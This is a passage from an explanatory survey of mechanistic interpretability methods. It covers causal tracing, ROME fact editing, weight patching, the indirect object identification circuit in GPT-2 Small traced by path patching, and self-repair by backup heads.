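Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. In one version they corrupted the prompt with noise, and in the other they swapped the subject for a different one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. They then restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the last subject token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak nearly disappeared when the subjects were swapped, and across different settings the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

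One possible reason is that noise puts the model in an off-distribution state. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this on another task, in which GPT-2 Small has to choose the right one of two names. Certain attention heads copy a name to the output, and on normal prompts they gave the right name 58% of their attention. When the researchers swapped the names, these heads worked as usual and attended to the other name. With noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier components that guide these heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. So noise had damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information.

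The two corruptions also test different things. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous building in a European capital, so it tests only what separates Paris from Rome. Noise removes much of the model's information about the subject, so restoring an activation can help just by bringing back the information that the subject is a building. A lower peak after a swap therefore doesn't prove that the peak with noise was an artefact. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it was, and on some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with swaps. They recommend swaps where a suitable pair of prompts exists, though the choice of pair can change which components rank highest.

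The noise also needs to be strong. Meng and colleagues usually used noise with three times the spread of the embeddings. When they used noise with the same spread as the embeddings, the right answer's probability barely fell, so there was little to restore. Other kinds of strong noise gave similar maps, but all share the off-distribution problem.

### Probability or logit difference

Changing the measure moves the effects to different words. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided the total by the same sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

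| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters most when the effect is measured by probability. With logit difference, it has only a small lead when the prompt is corrupted by a swap, and it falls behind the middle tokens when the prompt is corrupted with noise.

Part of the gap probably comes from the softmax. Suppose only two answers are possible and the corrupted logit difference is −4, which gives the right answer a probability of 2%. A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 12%, and one that adds 4 raises it to 50%. The second patch increases the logit difference by twice as much as the first, but it increases the probability by nearly five times as much. When the right answer starts out unlikely, the strongest location therefore stands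 out more if effects are measured by probability than by logit difference.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the task with two names, the right name had an average probability of 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Patching one head that reduces the right answer's logit lowered the probability by 2.2 points, too little to stand out from the variation among heads. The head stood out clearly when measured by the logit difference, which has no such floor. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly for this reason.

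### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP blocks at once because restoring a single one had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that information builds up over many layers. If the layers' contributions were additive, restoring several together would give the same result as restoring each separately and summing the gains. Zhang and Nanda compared joint restoration with this sum, corrupting the prompt with noise and measuring probability as in the original experiment. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

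The min(a, b) network shows how this can happen, since restoring a or b alone has no effect but restoring both brings the output back. In the transformer, several MLP blocks may need to work together, or a restored block may have little effect because the next block still adds corrupted information. Restoring the blocks together avoids both problems. The resulting peak is a real effect of the whole window, but it doesn't show that the centre layer is special. The peak at layer 15 was weak when layers were restored one at a time.

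The exact layer also depends on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper about a tool for such experiments, describes three prompts about the Eiffel Tower that all lead to "Paris". Tracing placed the fact in the same broad region each time, but at different layers: layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in".

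That region also appears in newer models, with some exceptions. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaMA-3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In all four, the main early effect came from MLP blocks at the subject's last token, although it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Park and Jo also used noise, probability and windows of layers, so their result does not check noise as a method. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that attention in the earliest layers contributes more than the MLP blocks in Qwen-based models. Park and Jo also saw an early contribution from attention in Qwen2.5, but ranked it second to the MLP blocks.

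### Using a location to edit a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the weights. An MLP block has two weight matrices. They treated the activations after the first as a key k that identifies the subject, and the second matrix W as a memory that returns a value v = Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it. It then changes W so that the Space Needle's key k* returns v*. In a simplified form, the new matrix is

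W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*, and multiplying it by a key at right angles to k* gives the same value as before. The full method also accounts for how often different keys occur, so that it changes other memories as little as possible.

In GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96% with paraphrases. For similar subjects, it preferred the correct answer in 75% of cases, down from 78% before the edit. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLP blocks there store the facts.

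In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and traced and edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the editing method ROME should work best on facts with a strong tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods normally change, but editing those facts within the normal range still succeeded.

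The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. On their own, these figures are limited evidence against tracing, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It helped most when the task was to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is the problem most like tracing itself.

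These results are compatible with the averages Meng and colleagues reported. Middle layers can have the strongest traces on average and also be good places to edit, even if the trace of a particular fact does not indicate where to edit that fact.

Hase and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model answers, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so an edited block can outweigh what other layers contribute, and ROME searches for a value that does this. A successful edit therefore doesn't require the original fact to be in that block. On this view, tracing can still correctly locate the information, and it did point to the token position where edits work best on average. Park and Jo relied on trial edits to choose layers.

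A further experiment weakens the case for treating a successful edit as proof of location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They used a probe to pick out the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful than a simple edit to random heads did. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them each matched the effect of retraining across all the heads. Truthfulness is a broader behaviour than recalling one fact, but the same concern applies to ROME, which also optimises what it inserts.

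*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers one explanation for the poor match between tracing and editing. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract it for the answer. Both affect the output, but tracing selected a larger share of the weights in the second group, and edits there held up less well. If this explanation is right, a location may still be useful for editing, provided the method can tell the two groups apart.

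### Patching weights instead of activations

A component can have a large effect merely because it passes on what an earlier one computed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two roles by comparing a base model with a version of it trained further to follow instructions. They give both models the same prompt, copy one component's weights from the instruction-trained model into the base model, and measure how much of the instruction-trained model's internal response this reproduces in the base model.

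An invented example shows why this differs from copying activations. A neuron multiplies its input by a weight, which is 0 in the base model and 1 in the trained model. A later head copies the neuron's output and has the same weights in both models. For an input of 1, the base model outputs 0 and the trained model outputs 1.

| Component changed in the base model | Output with its trained activation | Output with its trained weights |
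|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Head | 1 | 0 |

The head's activation restores the answer because it already contains the neuron's contribution. Its weights don't, because training changed only the neuron.

To measure the response in real models, Sun and colleagues first found a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. They then scored how closely the state at a chosen layer matched this direction:

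effect of a component = (score with its weights replaced − base score) / (trained score − base score)

One task was to write in capital letters. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly selected heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the selected heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The early neurons had large effects in both tests. These results are consistent with early neurons producing the signal and middle heads collecting it and passing it on.

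As further support, Sun and colleagues traced back from the 20 strongest heads to the neurons that feed them. Weight patching had also found about 35% of these neurons, on average over tasks and heads. However, some overlap is expected because both searches use the same weight differences between the two models.

Weight patching, like activation patching, can miss parts of a network that work only in combination. Removing a modest group of the early neurons made the behaviour collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for it. The method also needs a suitable pair of models, and it finds only weights that differ between them. Sun and colleagues tested it on instructions, not on facts. Applying it to the Space Needle would require one model that answers correctly and another that doesn't, such as the same model before and after it learned the fact.

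## Indirect object identification: a circuit traced by hand

Causal tracing points to a region of a network, such as the middle MLP blocks at one token. Wang and colleagues wanted a more detailed account of a simpler task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the next word. They looked for the individual attention heads that produce this prediction and tried to work out what each head does and which other heads it depends on. They identified a circuit of 26 heads, which became the most studied circuit in any language model.

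### The task and the corrupted prompts

In the example, "John" is the subject and "Mary" is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. To do the task correctly, the model has to output the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, and either name could come first.

They measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This measure compares only the two names. The right name had an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because the model also gives probability to words such as "the". The circuit therefore explains how the model ranks the two names,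 but not why it produces a name at all.

The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no answer is clearly right. Patching from these prompts identifies the components that respond to the repetition.

Wang and colleagues also used the three-name prompts to compute the averages for mean ablation. An average over ordinary task prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every such prompt repeats one. They averaged within each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

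### Path patching

Path patching restricts a change to one route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is either an input to later heads or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and store the output of every head.
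2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its three-name value. Hold every other head at its stored original value, but let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would take in during this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

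Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks all routes that pass through them. A route through an MLP block still counts as direct.

In an invented example, head A outputs 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the three-name prompt. Head B doubles A's output, and the logit difference is A + B, which is 2 + 4 = 6 on the original prompt. Patching A's output everywhere reduces the logit difference to 0. Path patching from A to the logits removes A's contribution of 2 but keeps B at 4, so the logit difference falls to 4 and A's direct effect is 2. Path patching from A to B keeps A's contribution of 2 but reduces B to 0, so the logit difference falls to 2 and A's effect through B is 4.

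### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues first searched for the heads that directly affect the logits. They then repeated the search with those heads as the receivers, averaging each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 at the last token sharply lowered the logit difference. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and both counts start at 0.) On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to "Mary". This suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues checked in two ways. Across prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also used the weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20%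 for an average head. They called the three heads Name Mover heads.

Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These Negative Name Mover heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the loss when they are wrong.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Mover heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head's attention depends on how well a query, computed at the position where the head writes, matches the keys at earlier positions. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before anything marks it as the answer, so they expected its key to contain little useful information. They therefore took the Name Mover heads' queries as receivers and found four heads that affect them: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four along this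 route made the Name Mover heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four the S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

The S-Inhibition heads might steer attention away from the name "John" or from the position where it first appeared. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from altered prompts into the model's run on the original prompt. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but changes the position of its first mention. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

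| Repeated name in the altered prompt | Same position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name ("John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name ("Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 if the position signal is the same and −1 if it is reversed, and name is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal. Adding words to the start of the altered prompts made no difference, so the position signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than an absolute position.

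The S-Inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", yet their output indicates where the first one was. Earlier heads must therefore write that information at the second "John". To find them, Wang and colleagues used the S-Inhibition heads' values as receivers and identified four heads. Two of them, the Duplicate Token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to the word after the first "John", here "went", as Induction heads do. Earlier research had found that Induction heads continue repeated sequences. After "A B … A", they attend to B and raise its logit.

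Induction heads depend on Previous Token heads, which record at each position which token came before it. Wang and colleagues found two Previous Token heads by path patching into the Induction heads' keys at "went". By path patching into the S-Inhibition heads' keys, they also found one more Duplicate Token head and two more Induction heads, all with less distinct attention patterns.

To check these roles outside the task, they gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. The two main Duplicate Token heads were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. The two main Induction heads were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and the Previous Token heads were the two that attended most to the preceding token. They also replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with outputs from prompts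 where the repeated name's position was changed. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. When they instead changed the repeated name and kept its position, the drop was under 8% as large. These heads therefore supply the position signal but little of the name signal.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it attends to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
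| Previous Token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Records that this word follows "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Same as the Duplicate Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Last token | Second "John" | Steers the Name Mover heads away from "John" |
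| Name Mover | 3 | Last token | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Last token | Varies | Takes over if the Name Mover heads are removed |

Together, the heads are said to carry out a three-step algorithm: identify the names in the sentence, remove any repeated names, and output the remaining one.

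Some of these roles have less support than others. Wang and colleagues say they skipped several checks for lack of time, such as whether the Duplicate Token heads' weights compare tokens for a match. They also didn't find out how Induction heads, known for predicting the next token, come to supply a position in this circuit.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether a Name Mover head's measured effect depends on the output of an S-Inhibition head. They set both heads' outputs directly and found that changing the S-Inhibition head's output typically changed the Name Mover head's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size, so the two heads' contributions to the logit difference are nearly additive. But the S-Inhibition heads are supposed to influence the Name Mover heads through their attention, which is bypassed when a Name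 Mover head's output is set directly, so the experiment doesn't test that part of the account.

### Three tests of the circuit

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C works normally, and F(M) the average for the full model M. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
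- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other circuit heads for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of that difference. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks in place for this test. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all the later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP blocks whose role the account doesn't explain.

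Completeness tests whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses. In the max(a, b) network, a circuit containing only a is perfectly faithful. But when K is a, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the full network still outputs 1, so the circuit is missing something. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the score reached 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks.

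The minimality criterion tests whether every head belongs in the circuit. A set K of other heads is removed first, because the effect of a redundant head may appear only after others are gone. For example, with the other three S-Inhibition heads removed, removing head 7.9 as well lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, a score of 0.68. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but this is a low threshold, and two of the Backup Name Mover heads only just reached it, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The score also ignores the direction of the change. With the other two Name Mover heads removed, removing head 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and the score counts this increase in favour of keeping the head.

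For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, perhaps because it left out the heads that lower the right answer's logit. The full circuit did better on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads from both the model and the simple circuit, the model performed much better than the circuit. However, the harder search found large failures in both circuits.

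### Both names repeated

If the model uses the proposed algorithm, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and "John" received a higher logit than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, that figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase.

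This result supports the idea that the model relies on repetition. But the model still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time, whereas an algorithm that removes every repeated name would have no name left to output.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar prompts, and it did better than the full model:

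| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

They traced the circuit's advantage to how the test works. The circuit includes the Duplicate Token and Induction heads only at the second "John". The test therefore replaces their activity at the second "Mary" with an average, so the S-Inhibition heads receive no signal that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John". The test thus supplies information about which name to avoid. This effect would go unnoticed with ordinary prompts, because they repeat only one name.

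When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found the same heads with some additional connections. The list of heads is therefore a more reliable description of what the model does than the three-step algorithm.

### Failures on ordinary prompts

A circuit can match the model on average and still give different answers on some prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the two differ most. They combined 1,000 ordinary task prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and replaced every connection outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt. They compared the circuit's output probabilities with the model's using the KL divergence, which adds up p(model) × ln[ p(model) / p(circuit) ] over all tokens, as the measure of missingness bias did over classes.

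If the model gives "Alicia" a probability of 90% and the circuit gives it 0.1%, that token alone adds 0.9 × ln(900) = 6.1.

When the corrupted prompt had the same place and object as the original, the divergence averaged 0.59, but it exceeded 2.49 for 1% of pairs and reached 8.83 in the worst case. The worst prompts look ordinary. In one, Alicia and Steven had fun at the hospital, and the prompt ended with "Steven gave a kiss to". The model's top answer was "Alicia" and the circuit's was "Steven". In all ten of the worst examples listed for this test, the model gave the right name and the circuit repeated the subject. In three of the ten, the corrupted prompt contained the subject's name, which may have favoured the wrong answer, but this can't explain the other seven.

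Seven of the ten prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only when the object is romantic. This is still a guess, because they didn't look for those components and their prompts used only eight different objects.

They also ran a harsher version in which the corrupted prompt could have a different place and object. The average divergence rose to 5.15, and in the worst cases the circuit often predicted "them". They defend this version by arguing that the proposed algorithm doesn't use the place or object. But the circuit also receives context from a different sentence, and that mismatch may cause some of the extra divergence.

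In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that Wang and colleagues described a circuit of specific connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. A head that stays in place can still pass information along connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested circuits in the same way. They conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researchers' choice of test.

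The result also depends on the replacement value. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) kept the same 26 heads but gave the other heads their activations from a single three-name prompt instead of an average over many. The logit difference fell by 1.44, about three times the gap that Wang and colleagues had reported. The 87% is thus a result for one kind of test on the average prompt, and it is a poor guide to how the circuit will do on a particular sentence.

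### Judgement and cost

Path patching measures the effect of a route, but Wang and colleagues chose which routes to measure. They studied attention heads and left the MLP blocks aside. At each stage they decided whether to trace a head's queries, keys or values, then sorted the heads they found into classes by looking at their attention patterns. They used a cut-off of 2% to select eight Backup Name Mover heads, a selection they call arbitrary.

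The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affected which heads ranked highest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by the effect of patching each one. With three-name prompts, one of the Induction heads ranked second. When the corrupted prompts exchanged the two names instead, all four Induction heads fell outside the top 26. Those prompts still repeat a name, so the activations of heads that detect repetition change less. Researchers who started with exchanged names might have missed this part of the circuit.

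The search is also expensive, because each new receiver requires a separate test of every earlier head. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, tried to reduce the cost with Accelerated Path Patching. It first narrows the field by pruning, a family of cheap methods for removing parts of a model that seem unimportant:

1. Score each head by the size of its weights and activations on the task, and discard the lowest-scoring heads, stopping just before performance drops sharply.
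2. Repeat this with scores based on the difference between a head's activations on clean and corrupted prompts.
3. Combine the heads that survived either round.
4. Run an automatic version of path patching on the combined set.

The two rounds retain different kinds of heads. Scores based on the difference between prompts favour heads that respond to a specific pattern, such as Induction heads, which ordinary pruning often discards. But a Previous Token head attends to the preceding token in any text, so these scores can understate its importance.

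Pruning removed an average of 56% of the heads from the search across four models and five tasks, and the whole procedure needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on the full model. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, automatic path patching found 21 heads that restored 97% of the logit difference. The accelerated version found 19 heads, 18 of them the same, but they restored only 82%. In GPT-2 Large, the accelerated version found fewer than half of the heads that the full search had found, and the restored share fell from 93% to 68%.

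Automated methods still require judgement, because someone has to set the thresholds. Andersen and colleagues keep a sender if its effect differs from the average by a chosen number of standard deviations, and they ignore a receiver if none of its senders reaches a minimum effect. On this task in GPT-2 Small, different thresholds gave circuits ranging from 13 heads that restored 27% of the logit difference to 115 heads that restored 114%. They leave the trade-off between circuit size and performance to the researcher.

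## Backup heads: what a patch measures when components interact

In GPT-2 Small's circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three Name Mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. With those heads removed, they searched again for heads that directly affect the logits and found others doing the same job. They called the eight strongest the Backup Name Mover heads. In the intact model, most of these heads have little effect when removed individually, so a search that tests single heads could easily miss them.

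In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads already behave much like Name Mover heads, two copy both names equally, and two copy "John", the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup comes from training with dropout, which favours models that still work without some of their parts.

### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets all later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct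 effect. It should have been at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they may need.

This happened because later layers changed what they contributed. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP blocks also lowered the top answer's logit less than before. When the removed layer was an attention layer in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it might still contribute in GPT-2 Small.

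Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. Even for a single head, self-repair was almost zero on some tokens, while on others the logit ended up higher than before the replacement.

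### Where the repair comes from

Part of it is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it,

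change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half of the expected drop of 0.5, although no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. The same rescaling matters less for a logit difference of 3.56, because 2% of that is only 0.07.

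Another part of the self-repair comes from components that oppose the answer. If an early head adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is 0.3x. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small works this way. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. It is one of the Negative Name Mover heads in the circuit for "Mary" and "John". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism. Rushing and Nanda found single neurons with a similar role. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP block often made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible varied from prompt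 to prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is mostly the release of existing opposition. They changed the outputs of Name Mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, from their normal values to their values on the same prompt with the names exchanged, and measured the contributions of ten later heads at each step. For seven of the ten, the contribution to the right answer rose almost linearly as the Name Mover signal weakened. Backup heads that switch on only in an emergency would not have responded until the signal had weakened enough. Head 10.7 had a slope seven times as steep as any other. The evidence covers ten heads in one small model, and the intermediate steps show that the response is smooth, not that it is exactly linear.

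Opposition between heads may not fully explain backup behavior. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes removing ten "retrieval heads" one after another from Pythia-410M, another small language model. As more heads were removed, copy suppression fell almost to nothing and the backup heads contributed more. But cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not produce this increase. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to changes that reach them by other routes.

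Components also often oppose each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, that each layer may refine a draft answer in the residual stream. If the Name Mover heads are missing, the draft still lacks a name, and a later head that can copy names supplies one. This is supported by an experiment in which the Backup Name Mover heads began to copy names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the Name Mover heads normally read. However, this substitution also removes the output of every component in between. Previous Token and Induction heads don't seem to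 have such backups, so the explanation can't hold for all heads.

### The interaction term

Whatever causes self-repair, it means that a head's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for how much. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input, and M the component under study. M(a) and M(a′) are its activations on the two inputs, and Y is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The experimenter needs four runs:

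- Y(a): the clean input, with nothing changed.
- Y(a′): the corrupted input, with nothing changed.
- Y(a, M(a′)): the clean input, with M's corrupted activation. This is noising.
- Y(a′, M(a)): the corrupted input, with M's clean activation. This is denoising.

The effects are then

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = denoising effect + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

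The denoising effect is what M achieves by itself, with everything around it corrupted. INT, the interaction, is how much M's effect changes when its surroundings are clean instead. In the earlier networks with two components, which output the smaller value, the larger value or the average, the interaction for either component is:

| Output | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
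| Smaller value (min) | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 |
| Larger value (max) | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

An interaction is positive when a component contributes more while the others are working, and negative when it contributes less, for example because the others can already perform the same function.

The interaction vanishes if everything after M is affine, meaning that it computes a weighted sum plus a constant. Changing M then has the same effect whatever else is in the sum. Otherwise the size of the interaction depends on how far the change of input moves M, how far it moves the rest of the residual stream, and how sharply the later computation curves:

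|INT| ≤ (change in M) × (change in the rest) × (largest curvature)

For example, let the output be the square of the sum of M and the rest, with both equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. INT is then 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If a milder corruption moves each from 0.5 to 0, INT is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, so halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter. If the output were three times the sum instead of its square, INT with the original values would be 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0.

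Prompts that differ more therefore tend to produce larger interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by noising and by denoising and compared the two rankings. For subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only changes a word between singular and plural, the rank correlation was 0.996 (1 would be perfect agreement). For the task with "Mary" and "John", it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15, so noising and denoising ranked the heads very differently.

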